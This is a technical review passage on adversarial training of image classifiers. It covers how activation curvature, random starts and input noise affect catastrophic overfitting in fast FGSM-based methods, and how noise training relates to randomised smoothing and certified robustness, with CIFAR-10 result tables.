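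| 1 | 0.5 | 56.2 | 48.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7 | 49.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0 | 49.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2 | 50.6 |

Low curvature isn't enough to make a network robust, since the top row has the lowest curvature but the worst test accuracy. Low curvature does reduce the gap between training and test accuracy, from 38.6 points to 1.8. The network with β = 0.5 has almost no gap because it can't fit the training images well.

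A smaller gap is still useful in long training runs. Networks trained with PGD often suffer from robust overfitting, a slow decline in robust test accuracy late in training, whereas catastrophic overfitting is much more sudden. On CIFAR-100, robust test accuracy peaked at 25.9% and ended at 18.8% for a ReLU network, but peaked at 25.8% and ended at 24.3% for a network with β = 1. Low curvature reduced this decline but didn't raise the peak.

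The effect doesn't depend on smoothness. Singla and colleagues also tried LeakyReLU, which has a kink at zero like ReLU, but with a smaller change in slope. With a slope of 0.5 for negative inputs, the accuracy gap between training and test images was 4 points, compared with 33 for ReLU. Test accuracy was again slightly lower, at 48.7% compared with 49.5%.

In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) looked for the best amount of curvature by varying the sharpness of three families of activations, one of them Swish, in 50 steps each. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose until the largest second derivative reached about 4, was highest between 4 and 10, and then declined. The three families gave nearly the same curve up to about 15. The peak was in the same range for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for two sizes of network, and for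 three versions of adversarial training. Singla and colleagues got their best result at a second derivative of 5, which is also in this range.

With a largest second derivative of 7, the three families scored between 54.5% and 54.8% on CIFAR-10. ReLU scored 51.4%, and ordinary Swish, whose largest second derivative is 0.5, scored 48.1%. Each setting had only one training run, but the same pattern appeared in so many series of runs that it is unlikely to be noise. Other properties of the activation also matter. ELU has a higher largest second derivative than GeLU (1.0 versus 0.8) but scored 43.1%, while GeLU scored 51.7%.

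Yu and colleagues say robustness falls at the lower end of the range because too little curvature limits what a network can express. Ordinary training on clean images gives this explanation some support, since clean accuracy also fell when the value was below 4. But the sharpness of these activations doesn't actually limit what a network can express. Multiplying the input of Swish with β = 1 by any other β and dividing its output by the same β gives Swish with that β, and a network can do both by rescaling its weights. The sharpness must therefore work by making some networks easier to reach in training than others, for example because training starts from small weights and weight decay keeps them small.

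For the upper end, Yu and colleagues point to the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, whose diagonal entries were smallest when the activation's second derivative was between 4 and 10. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, 2021) found that, across many kinds of adversarial training, networks whose loss is flatter in the weights tend to be more robust on new images. But an attacker changes the input rather than the weights, and Yu and colleagues measured the Hessian on networks without adversarial training. Their results therefore show that the amount of curvature in the activations matters, but provide little evidence about whether the loss's curvature in the input is the reason.

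### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that networks become more robust as their loss becomes more linear. The two claims seem to contradict each other, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their result somewhat surprising.

Most of the conflict disappears once slope and curvature are kept apart. The 2014 argument, that many tiny changes to pixels add up to a large change in the output, is about how steep the model is for an attacker who can change every pixel. Linearity makes the best attack easy to calculate, but the attack does little damage if the slope is small. The lower bound from the theorem gives these safe distances for a margin of c = 1:

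- 0.1 for a steep, straight surface (gradient 10, curvature 0)
- 0.4 for a gentle, curved surface (gradient 0.1, curvature 12)
- 10 for a gentle, straight surface (gradient 0.1, curvature 0).

Both loss surfaces are linear, but the gentle one is a hundred times harder to attack than the steep one. Adversarial training aims for a gentle surface rather than the steep kind that Goodfellow and colleagues warned about.

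Ordinary networks are only partly linear over the distances that adversarial perturbations cover. With a budget of 4/255, FGSM left 38.0% of images correctly classified by the original ResNet-18, compared with 0.2% for PGD-20. If the loss had been linear within that budget, FGSM would have found the worst perturbation for every image and done as well as PGD. The linear account explains why one step fools most images, but not why several steps fool nearly all of them.

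Goodfellow and colleagues were also concerned with the linearity of the model's output, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues were concerned with the linearity of its loss. Even a model with linear scores has a curved loss, because cross-entropy is curved. For a linear model with two classes and weights w, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian is p(1 − p)‖w‖², where p is again the probability of the correct class. The only way to lower this curvature at a given p is to make the weights smaller, which also reduces the slope that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples.

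## Why does a random start help?

The random start in FGSM-RS helps only at perturbation budgets where plain FGSM collapses. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, plain FGSM worked up to 6/255 and FGSM-RS up to 9/255. At smaller budgets, the random start slightly reduced robustness. When de Jorge and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, those trained with FGSM-RS were 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5 points less robust than those trained with plain FGSM. A good explanation therefore has to account for why noise postpones the collapse to larger budgets.

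### More varied training examples

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start gives the network more varied perturbations to learn from. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε, so the network trains only on the corners of the budget and may learn to resist only those. With a random start and a step of 1.25ε, 62.5% of the pixels still end at the edge of the budget, but the rest end between 0.25ε and ε from their original values.

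Two observations fit this idea. When Wong and colleagues attacked a collapsed network with PGD, many of the pixel changes were smaller than ε, whereas most were the full ε when they attacked a robust network. Training also collapsed with a step of 2ε, which changes every pixel by the full ε wherever it starts.

On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, they also tested which of their changes to Tramèr and colleagues' half-random, half-gradient step mattered. The random part of that step always lands on a corner of a box half the size of the budget. The table gives robust accuracy over ten seeds.

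| Random start | Gradient step | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Corner of the half-size box | 0.15 | 34.6 ± 36.1 |
| Corner of the half-size box | 0.30 | 26.5 ± 32.5 |
| Anywhere in the budget | 0.15 | 72.9 ± 10.4 |
| Anywhere in the budget | 0.30 | 86.2 ± 0.8 |

Spreading the starting points over the whole budget made the largest difference. Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020) gave the same reason for their own method in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*. Their method adds noise to the image and then takes a full FGSM step without clipping the result to the budget.

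Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by removing the variety of perturbations from PGD training, which works. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255, but moved each finished perturbation to a corner of the budget, so that no pixel was only partly changed. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Plain FGSM training, which also uses only corners, reached 0.00%.

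This experiment shows that a network can become robust without training on points inside the budget. The paper concludes that robustness depends on finding a corner with a high enough loss, which PGD can do because it recomputes the gradient at every step. But PGD training doesn't collapse at this budget, so the experiment can't show whether variety helps a one-step method avoid collapse.

There is some evidence that a random start may help by making the perturbations more varied. For each image, de Jorge and colleagues counted how many directions it takes to account for 90% of the variance in its perturbations over several epochs. Before any collapse, N-FGSM had the most varied perturbations, followed by PGD-10, then FGSM-RS, with plain FGSM just behind. N-FGSM and PGD-10 were also the two methods that did not collapse. After FGSM and FGSM-RS collapsed, however, their perturbations became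 more varied than those of PGD, so variety doesn't guarantee a useful attack.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) makes the argument again, attributing the collapse to the restricted directions of a single step. Its measurements don't clearly support this, because perturbations for images of the same class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, which suggests more variety.

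### Shorter perturbations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed that the random start helps only because it makes the perturbation shorter. Every FGSM perturbation has an l2 length of ε√n, where n is the number of inputs. With a random start, the gradient step pushes some pixels back towards their original values, and clipping cuts off whatever goes past the edge. For a step of size α, they proved that

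E‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

In high dimensions the two sides are nearly equal. For the recommended step of 1.25ε, one can check the result by hand:

1. 62.5% of the pixels move by ε, which contributes 0.625ε² to the mean square.
2. The other 37.5% lie evenly between 0.25ε and ε. Their mean square is 0.4375ε², so they contribute 0.164ε².
3. The total is 0.789ε², and its square root is 0.89ε.

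At a budget of 8/255, an FGSM-RS perturbation is therefore about as long as a plain FGSM perturbation with a step of 7/255. With a step of 2ε, the formula gives the same length as plain FGSM with a step of ε, so the collapse that Wong and colleagues saw at 2ε is consistent with both this explanation and theirs.

The perturbation's length matters because the second-order error of the linear approximation grows with the square of that length. Cutting the length to 0.89 of its original value should reduce the error by about a fifth. Andriushchenko and Flammarion confirmed the trend in ReLU networks by setting some entries of 8/255 perturbations to zero. This reduced the l2 length without changing the largest change to any pixel, and the linear approximation became more accurate as the length fell.

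If length is all that matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do as well as FGSM-RS. They trained both for a budget of 8/255, using early stopping to keep the network from before any collapse:

- 36.35% robust accuracy for FGSM with a step of 8/255
- 45.35% for FGSM with a step of 7/255
- 45.60% for FGSM-RS with a step of 10/255.

The second and third results are nearly the same, so a network can reach this level of robustness without randomness. A random start did not help two-step PGD either. It lowered robust accuracy from 48.4% to 45.1%, and doubling the step size brought it back only to 48.1%.

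However, because of early stopping, this test measures how robust a network becomes before it collapses rather than whether it collapses. Training with a 7/255 step is the same as plain FGSM training at a budget of 7/255, and plain FGSM already stops working at 6/255. FGSM-RS works up to a budget of 9/255, where its perturbations are as long as those of plain FGSM at 8/255. If only length mattered, FGSM-RS should have failed before its budget reached 8/255.

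The MNIST results in the table above are also hard to explain by perturbation length. If the random signs are independent of the gradient's signs, the four perturbations are about 0.71, 0.79, 0.66 and 0.82 times as long as plain FGSM's, in the order of the table. The longest gave the best and most consistent results.

### N-FGSM: longer perturbations that don't collapse

N-FGSM, the method of de Jorge and colleagues, gives much stronger evidence against the length explanation. It treats the noise as a change to the training image and not as part of the attack:

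1. Add noise η to the image, with each entry uniform between −k and k. The default k is 2ε, twice the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the noisy image and take a full FGSM step of size ε from there.
3. Train on the result without clipping it back to the budget.

With N-FGSM's default settings, a pixel can change by up to 3ε, or 24/255 at the usual budget. The mean squared length of the perturbation is n(k²/3 + α²), or 7/3 · nε². N-FGSM perturbations are therefore about 1.5 times as long as those of plain FGSM and 1.7 times as long as those of FGSM-RS. Yet N-FGSM reached 41.6% robust accuracy at 10/255 and 27.7% at 16/255, while FGSM and FGSM-RS had 0% at both.

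De Jorge and colleagues then varied the noise and the step separately at a budget of 8/255. The lengths in the table come from the two formulas above and are relative to plain FGSM.

| Largest noise | Gradient step | Clipped to budget | Relative length | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8/255 | No effect | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 (FGSM-RS) | 10/255 | Yes | 0.89 | 46.1 |
| 4/255 | 8/255 | No | 1.04 | 47.9 |
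| 8/255 | 8/255 | No | 1.15 | 48.2 |
| 16/255 (N-FGSM) | 8/255 | No | 1.53 | 48.1 |
| 4/255 | 10/255 | No | 1.28 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | 10/255 | No | 1.38 | 49.7 |
| 16/255 | 10/255 | No | 1.70 | 49.8 |
| 8/255 | 12/255 | No | 1.61 | 0.0 |

A random start can't be working only by shortening the perturbation, because adding a little noise to plain FGSM made the perturbation 4% longer and still raised robust accuracy from zero to 47.9%. With a step of 10/255, training collapsed with the shortest of the three unclipped perturbations but not with the two longer ones. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave almost identical results, so the exact shape of the noise distribution doesn't seem to matter.

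The noise accounts for only part of the benefit. Training on noisy images without a gradient step gave some robustness at small perturbation budgets but little at larger ones. With a longer gradient step and no noise, robust accuracy stayed at zero.

Clipping reduces robustness because it removes part of the gradient step. For example, with noise of up to 2ε, a step of ε, and clipping to a budget of ε, a quarter of the pixels start beyond the budget in the gradient's direction, so clipping cancels their step completely. Averaged over all pixels, the gradient step moves the perturbation by only half of ε. In the experiments of de Jorge and colleagues, clipping lowered robust accuracy at 8/255, and lowered it further as the noise increased. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, had already found that removing the clipping from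 FGSM-RS raised its robust accuracy from 43.6% to 47.6% and let it work up to 11/255 instead of 8/255.

*Make Some Noise* also plots the loss around a test image, along the FGSM direction and a random one. The surfaces are badly distorted for the collapsed FGSM and FGSM-RS networks and almost flat for N-FGSM and GradAlign. Tramèr and colleagues had introduced their random step to help the attack escape misleading peaks close to the image. De Jorge and colleagues argue that enough noise during training stops those peaks from forming. The plots fit this view, but they can't separate cause from effect, because any network that avoids collapse should have a smoother surface.

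*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation: FGSM-RS works because it can recover from collapse, not because it avoids it. That can't be how N-FGSM works, because De Jorge and colleagues tracked its accuracy through a long training run on CIFAR-10 and saw no collapse.

### From GradAlign to noise alone

In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) arrived at nearly the same method differently, by simplifying GradAlign in two steps. GradAlign compares the gradients at an image and a noisy copy of it.

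First, they attacked both the image and its noisy copy with FGSM and penalised differences between the network's outputs on the two results. This took about half as long as GradAlign and worked slightly better. They then dropped the penalty and trained on a weighted mixture of the two attacked images. The collapse went away as they gave the noisy copy more weight, and giving it all the weight worked about as well as the penalty. That final version is just FGSM training on noisy images, which they called NoiseAug. It is N-FGSM with noise of up to 3ε instead of 2ε.

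These are their results on CIFAR-10, with training time relative to ordinary training:

| Training method | Robust accuracy, 8/255 (%) | Robust accuracy, 16/255 (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2 |
| FGSM-RS | 45.3 | 0.0 | 2 |
| GradAlign | 47.1 | 27.0 | 8 |
| NoiseAug | 48.2 | 29.4 | 2 |
| PGD-10 | 50.6 | 32.9 | 11 |

Niu and colleagues see the random start and GradAlign as two forms of noise augmentation. When they combined NoiseAug with a random start for the attack, robust accuracy fell from 48.2% to 46.4% at 8/255 and from 29.4% to 25.8% at 16/255. When the image is already noisy, a random start seems only to weaken the attack. This also explains why FGSM-RS is slightly worse than plain FGSM at small budgets, where there is no collapse to prevent.

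The amount of noise matters more at large budgets. At 8/255, uniform noise of ε to 4ε gave between 47% and 48%. At 16/255, noise of up to ε gave an average of 16.4% with a standard deviation of 13.4 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed, while 2ε gave a steady 28.3%.

Noise also makes the training images more varied, but extra variety alone isn't enough to prevent collapse. Niu and colleagues replaced the noise with three other common augmentations: Cutout, which blanks out part of an image; Mixup, which blends two images; and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. All three left robust accuracy at zero at a budget of 16/255, although they did reduce robust overfitting, which noise barely affected.

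Of these augmentations, only noise raised gradient alignment. It also did so in ordinary training, where there was no FGSM attack and no collapse, so it seems to make the loss surface more linear directly. Results from FGSM training alone would be weak evidence for this, because any collapse lowers alignment and noise might have raised it only by preventing collapse.

Niu and colleagues' intuition is that a network trained on noisy images learns features that respond less to noise. If noise barely changes the features, it also barely changes which units are on, so the gradient keeps its direction. In a small network with four filters, plain FGSM training produced a filter that strongly amplifies noise, but training with noise or GradAlign did not. Another interpretation is that the noise smooths the loss by averaging it over nearby images.

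### Is noise necessary?

Other ways of straightening the loss surface also prevent collapse, so Niu and colleagues are probably wrong that noise is the essential ingredient of GradAlign. Andriushchenko and Flammarion combined plain FGSM training with CURE's curvature penalty, which uses no random noise, and got robust accuracy of 47.3% at 8/255 and 25.4% at 16/255. These are close to their results for GradAlign (47.6% and 28.9%).

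*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) also avoids collapse at 8/255 without noise. It attributes the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels, and adjusts the norm of the attack to match how concentrated they are. Noise is therefore one of several ways to prevent collapse.

A random start does not always help. On SVHN at 8/255, FGSM-RS collapsed, as plain FGSM did. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM-RS collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1%, while plain FGSM reached 20.6%. Neither the variety explanation nor the length explanation predicts this, since FGSM-RS perturbations are both more varied and shorter than those of plain FGSM.

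De Jorge and colleagues later got the opposite result on ImageNet at the same budget, with 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.5% for FGSM-RS. Both results appear to come from single runs, and the training recipes differed in details such as image resizing. Most likely, 6/255 is close to the point where both methods collapse on ImageNet, so small differences in training decide which one fails. Neither run is good evidence for or against a particular explanation.

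N-FGSM reached 17.1% in the same comparison, but with a gradient step of 4/255 instead of 6/255. Its perturbations were therefore shorter than those of plain FGSM, so its success could come from the shorter step as much as from the noise.

### How long a step the noise can support

The length explanation holds in a narrower form. The length of the gradient step matters, rather than the length of the whole perturbation, and the safe length depends on the noise. In the experiments at 8/255, noise of up to 4/255 was enough for a step of 8/255 but not for one of 10/255. Noise of up to 8/255 was enough for a step of 10/255 but not for one of 12/255. These results fit the idea that noise keeps the surface straight over a certain distance and that training fails when the step goes beyond it.

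De Jorge and colleagues found that shortening the step can also work better than adding noise when N-FGSM's default settings fail. This happened with a wide network on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255, where they cut the step to 8/255. The default settings also failed for this network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, but there they doubled the noise to 4ε instead, which gave the network some robustness.

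## Is fast adversarial training a form of randomised smoothing?

Averaging a jagged surface over random noise makes it smoother, so the random start in FGSM-RS may work by smoothing the loss. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*, make this case. "Smoothing" has several meanings in this field, and they are easy to mix up because all of them involve adding noise to an input:

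- Optimisation smoothing averages a function over noise so that an optimiser can take longer steps on it.
- Certified smoothing has a network classify many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote.
- Noise training trains an ordinary network on noisy images, which smooths the function it learns.

Chen and colleagues have optimisation smoothing in mind.

### Optimisation smoothing

An optimiser can safely take long steps only where the gradient changes slowly. Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright (2012), in *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization*, dealt with functions whose gradient jumps by replacing the function f with an average:

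f_u(x) = E f(x + uξ), with each entry of ξ uniform between −1 and 1

If no entry of f's gradient is ever larger than L₀, then

‖∇f_u(x) − ∇f_u(x′)‖∞ ≤ (L₀/u) · ‖x − x′‖₁

Doubling the noise u halves this limit on how fast the gradient can change, so ordinary gradient descent can take steps twice as long. For example, the slope of |x| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, but the averaged function is x²/(2u) + u/2 between −u and u, where its slope rises steadily from −1 to 1.

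In most applications x stands for a model's weights, but Chen and colleagues apply the idea to pixels. Duchi and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges when minimising convex functions, so their proof doesn't cover an attacker's search for the highest loss. The bound above still applies, because its proof relies only on the limit on the gradient's size.

Averaging removes only detail finer than the noise. The two-input loss from earlier sections, x₁ + 2x₂², has constant curvature, so averaging it adds a constant (2u²/3) and does not change its gradient or curvature.

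### Certified smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, ask a base network for its answer, and repeat this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. Suppose the top class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has probability p_B. Then no perturbation with an l2 length below

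R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1), p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. If p_A rises to 0.99 and p_B falls to 0.01, it is 0.58.

With two classes, the proof uses the base network that would lose votes fastest as the image moves, so the resulting bound holds for every base network. This worst-case network has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the perturbation. If the image moves a distance r straight towards the boundary, the share of votes for the right class falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

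The guarantee covers the vote, not the base network. A network that classifies 99% of noisy copies correctly may still misclassify an image very close to the clean one, because the theorem doesn't restrict where the other 1% lie. For a linear base classifier, the vote always agrees with the classifier, so smoothing certifies the existing margin without increasing it.

Certification takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, that many copies can certify a radius of only about 4σ.

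### Noise training as a curvature penalty

Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that training on noisy inputs acts like adding a penalty to the loss, and de Jorge and colleagues point to theory of this kind to explain why N-FGSM avoids collapse. For noise η with independent entries, uniform between −ε and ε, one can derive the penalty from the second-order formula for the loss:

1. The loss at the noisy image is approximately L(x) + g · η + ½ηᵀHη.
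2. Each entry of η averages zero, so the gradient term disappears on average.
3. The entries are independent, so the products ηᵢηⱼ also average zero when i ≠ j. Only the diagonal of H remains.
4. The average of ηᵢ² is ε²/3.

This gives

E L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + (ε²/6) · tr(H)

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries and also of its eigenvalues. In the two-input example the trace is 4, so with ε = 0.5 the penalty is 0.167.

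Positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the trace, so it doesn't measure how straight the surface is. A surface that bends downwards away from the image lowers the penalty. Gradient masking relies on this kind of bend, so the trace penalty alone can't explain why noise prevents masking.

With two classes and a ReLU network, the trace inside one linear piece is p(1 − p)‖∇m‖², where m is the margin between the two scores and p is the probability of the correct class. Noise training therefore pushes the network towards scores that change slowly with the pixels, as adversarial training does, but much more weakly.

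### FGSM-RS as one step on a smoothed loss

Chen and colleagues start from a dilemma. A one-step attack needs a step close to ε, or the perturbation will never reach the edge of the budget, but a step that long may be too long for the loss surface. Their answer is to smooth the surface. The attacker's problem becomes

max over δ of E L(x + δ + uξ, y)

with δ + uξ inside the budget. If one sets u = ε, draws a single ξ instead of averaging, and takes a single gradient step from δ = 0, the result is FGSM-RS.

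As evidence, Chen and colleagues plotted how much the attack raised the loss, L(x + δ) − L(x), while they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. PGD raised the loss throughout training, and FGSM-RS raised it by a similar amount, apart from occasional failures. Plain FGSM lowered the loss, and they conclude that its step was too long.

Plain FGSM overshoots in that plot, as it does in the earlier example of x − 2x², but the overshoot could as easily be a result of the collapse as its cause. In the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked, full-length FGSM steps found nearly as much loss as PGD for about twenty epochs, so the step became too long only when training made the loss surface more curved.

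Chen and colleagues also found that, during training, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian was generally smaller at randomly perturbed images than at clean ones. This slightly supports their case, since the largest eigenvalue of an averaged Hessian can't exceed the average of the largest eigenvalues. However, it mainly shows that the surface is less curved a short distance from the training image. An attack can exploit this by starting there, without any averaging.

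The random start doesn't make training reliable. In ten runs with a step of 10/255, the best network reached 46.30% robust accuracy and the mean was 42.11%. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower mean to many failed runs. No run can have ended at zero, because nine runs at 46.30% and one at zero would average 41.67%. Either the failures were partial or the reported networks were saved before their accuracy collapsed.

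### Backward smoothing

More noise should make the loss smoother still, but Chen and colleagues saw no way to use it, since the noise has to fit inside the budget. They also noted that random noise of the permitted size barely changes a network's output. Their method, backward smoothing, therefore puts the noise on the output and works back to the pixels:

1. Add a random number between −1 and 1 to each of the network's class scores for the clean image.
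2. Take one gradient step on the pixels towards an image that would produce those altered scores.
3. Take one attack step of 8/255 from there, and clip the result to the budget.

They combined this start with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that uses the ordinary loss on clean images and penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255 and a 100-step PGD attack:

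| Training method | Robust accuracy (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 46.30 | 82 |
| FGSM-RS with two steps | 49.91 | 127 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 51.14 | 430 |
| TRADES, one step | 46.98 | 126 |
| TRADES, two steps | 48.78 | 164 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 52.74 | 482 |
| Backward smoothing | 52.50 | 164 |

Backward smoothing nearly matches the robustness of full TRADES in a third of the training time. It remains robust under AutoAttack, where a wider network trained this way scored 51.1%, compared with 53.1% for full TRADES and 48.2% for two-step TRADES. The gap to full TRADES is larger at a perturbation limit of 12/255, where backward smoothing scored 35.2% and full TRADES scored 39.1%.

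It is less clear that smoothing produced the gain. When Chen and colleagues used a backward start with the ordinary adversarial loss instead of TRADES, robust accuracy was 47.96%. This was higher than with FGSM-RS but lower than the 49.91% from taking a second ordinary gradient step, which needs about as much computation.

TRADES may benefit more because its attack tries to maximise the difference between the outputs on the clean and altered images. That difference has its minimum, zero, at the clean image, so the gradient there is also zero and gives the attack no direction. Random pixel noise hardly changes the output, so starting from it gives a poor direction. A starting point that already changes the output noticeably should give a much better direction, whether or not it smooths anything.

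### Does the averaging matter?

FGSM-RS uses a single noise sample instead of averaging over many. Duchi and colleagues bound the typical error of a single-sample gradient, and for some functions this error is as large as the gradient itself. For |x| at zero, every sample gives a slope of 1 or −1, although the smoothed function is flat there. Their algorithm reduces the error by averaging several samples per step and taking many steps. FGSM-RS takes only one step per attack, so errors can't cancel within an attack.

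When Chen and colleagues tested backward smoothing, using more random points barely improved robustness, which suggests that averaging isn't what makes the attack work. Robust accuracy was 52.50% with 1 point, 52.67% with 2, 52.70% with 5 and 52.73% with 10, while training time tripled. MultiGrad, a fast method that computes gradients at several random points around each image, comes closer to a true average than FGSM-RS does, but de Jorge and colleagues found that it still collapses in some settings.

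A single sample can even work better than the average. In the two-input example, the averaged gradient at the origin equals the ordinary gradient, so an attack that follows it reaches only half the maximum loss. With a single random start, the attack almost always pushes x₂ outwards as well.

Fast adversarial training still averages over noise, but it does so across the training run. Over 30 epochs, a network is trained on each image with 30 different noise samples, and the weight updates lower the average loss over them. The network therefore has to do well at attacked points all around the image, which is hard with a surface that bends sharply in just the right place. This version of the argument treats noise as part of the training data, as N-FGSM does, and doesn't require any single attack to follow a smoothed gradient.

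N-FGSM's long perturbations fit the smoothing argument better than they fit the view that a random start works by shortening the perturbation. N-FGSM also avoids the obstacle that led to backward smoothing, because it lets the noise exceed the perturbation budget during training. The bound of Duchi and colleagues predicts that more noise allows longer steps. De Jorge and colleagues observed this in their experiments, but doubling the noise lengthened the longest step that worked by only a quarter.

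### Why noise can't replace the gradient step

Noise can help a one-step attack, but it is a very poor attack by itself. Suppose the loss is linear and all 3,072 entries of its gradient for a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, a. FGSM shifts each input value by ε in the direction that increases the loss, which raises the loss by 3,072εa.

Random noise moves about half the pixels the wrong way. Each pixel changes the loss by a random amount with standard deviation εa/√3, and the standard deviation of the total is

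εa · √(3,072/3) = 32εa

Noise therefore typically shifts the loss by 32/3,072, or 1/96, as much as FGSM does, and half the time it lowers the loss. For any gradient g, this ratio is ‖g‖₂ / (√3 · ‖g‖₁). It is larger when a few pixels dominate the gradient, but it only gets near one half when a single pixel has almost all of it.

The difference in the training signal is greater still, because the upward and downward shifts in the loss from random noise cancel on average, leaving only the curvature penalty. With two classes and p = 0.9, an attacker must lower the margin by 2.2 to change the answer. If FGSM can just do so, its step adds 0.22 to the loss, to first order. For random noise of the same size, the trace penalty formula gives an average increase of about 0.00002, some 9,000 times less. Training only on such noise therefore provides almost no signal for robustness.

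Because of the factor of 96, noise moves an image along the FGSM direction by only about a hundredth of the length of an FGSM step. Averaging over the noise therefore can't flatten a hump halfway along the step, like the one Teymourian and colleagues found in a collapsed network. Noise could still remove the hump if the hump exists only in a narrow region around the clean image, because the noise moves the image a long way in total across the other 3,071 directions.

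### Networks trained on noise alone

Experimental results agree with the calculation as long as the noise is small. Goodfellow et al. and de Jorge et al. found that noise alone gave little protection except at small budgets. Backward smoothing reached 39.26% without its attack step, but it still uses a gradient step to find the starting point, so it doesn't count as noise training.

Much larger noise does produce some robustness. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) trained networks on four datasets with added Gaussian noise and attacked them with 20-step PGD under l2 budgets, with and without a vote at test time. At relatively low noise levels, the networks were about as robust without the vote as with it, so the training, rather than the vote, seems to account for much of the measured robustness there.

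These results don't carry over to the usual l∞ budget of 8/255, which allows perturbations with an l2 length of up to 1.74. Noise with σ = 0.25, a common choice in certified smoothing, has about 190 times the variance of the noise in FGSM-RS, and the penalty grows in proportion to the variance. Clean accuracy also falls as the noise grows. The smoothed ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues reached 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0.

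Gao and colleagues attribute this loss of accuracy to a shrinking set of functions that the network can fit. Once the noise is large enough, the noisy copies of one training image overlap with those of its neighbours, and the network can learn a neighbour's label for that image instead of its own. They tested this on handwritten digits with random labels. Without noise, the network memorised every label, but as the noise grew it memorised fewer.

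Whether noise training helps a voting classifier depends on the data. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that for certain distributions in which separate regions of the same class lie far apart, noise training can only hurt clean accuracy, because smoothing shrinks each region and noise training shrinks it further. It can help when the regions are close enough to support each other, and CIFAR-10 and MNIST appear to be datasets where it helps. The best noise level for training can differ from the level used for the vote, although most people use the same one for both.

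*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) found that the shrinking affects some classes much more than others. With σ = 0.12 for both training and voting, accuracy was 67% on cats and 92% on cars. With σ = 1.00 for both, it was 22% on cats and 68% on ships. Training on noisy copies doesn't necessarily correct this, because it minimises the average loss over those copies, whereas the vote depends on the average prediction.

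### Adversarial training for a voting classifier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, combined the two approaches. They attack the smoothed classifier directly, by looking for the point x′ that maximises

−log E[ F(x′ + η) ]

where F is the probability that the base network gives the correct class. The similar expression E[ −log F(x′ + η) ] averages the loss instead of the prediction, and this is the form that Chen and colleagues use. If two noisy copies give the correct class probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the loss of the average is 0.69 and the average loss is 1.97. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacks on the average loss and found them ineffective against a voting classifier.

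Salman and colleagues then added noise to these adversarial examples, trained networks on them, and certified the networks by voting as before. For each radius, the table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the best network classified correctly with a certificate.

| Certified l2 radius | Noise training (%) | Noise and adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 58 |
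| 1.0 | 22 | 38 |
| 1.75 | 10 | 24 |
| 2.25 | 4 | 16 |

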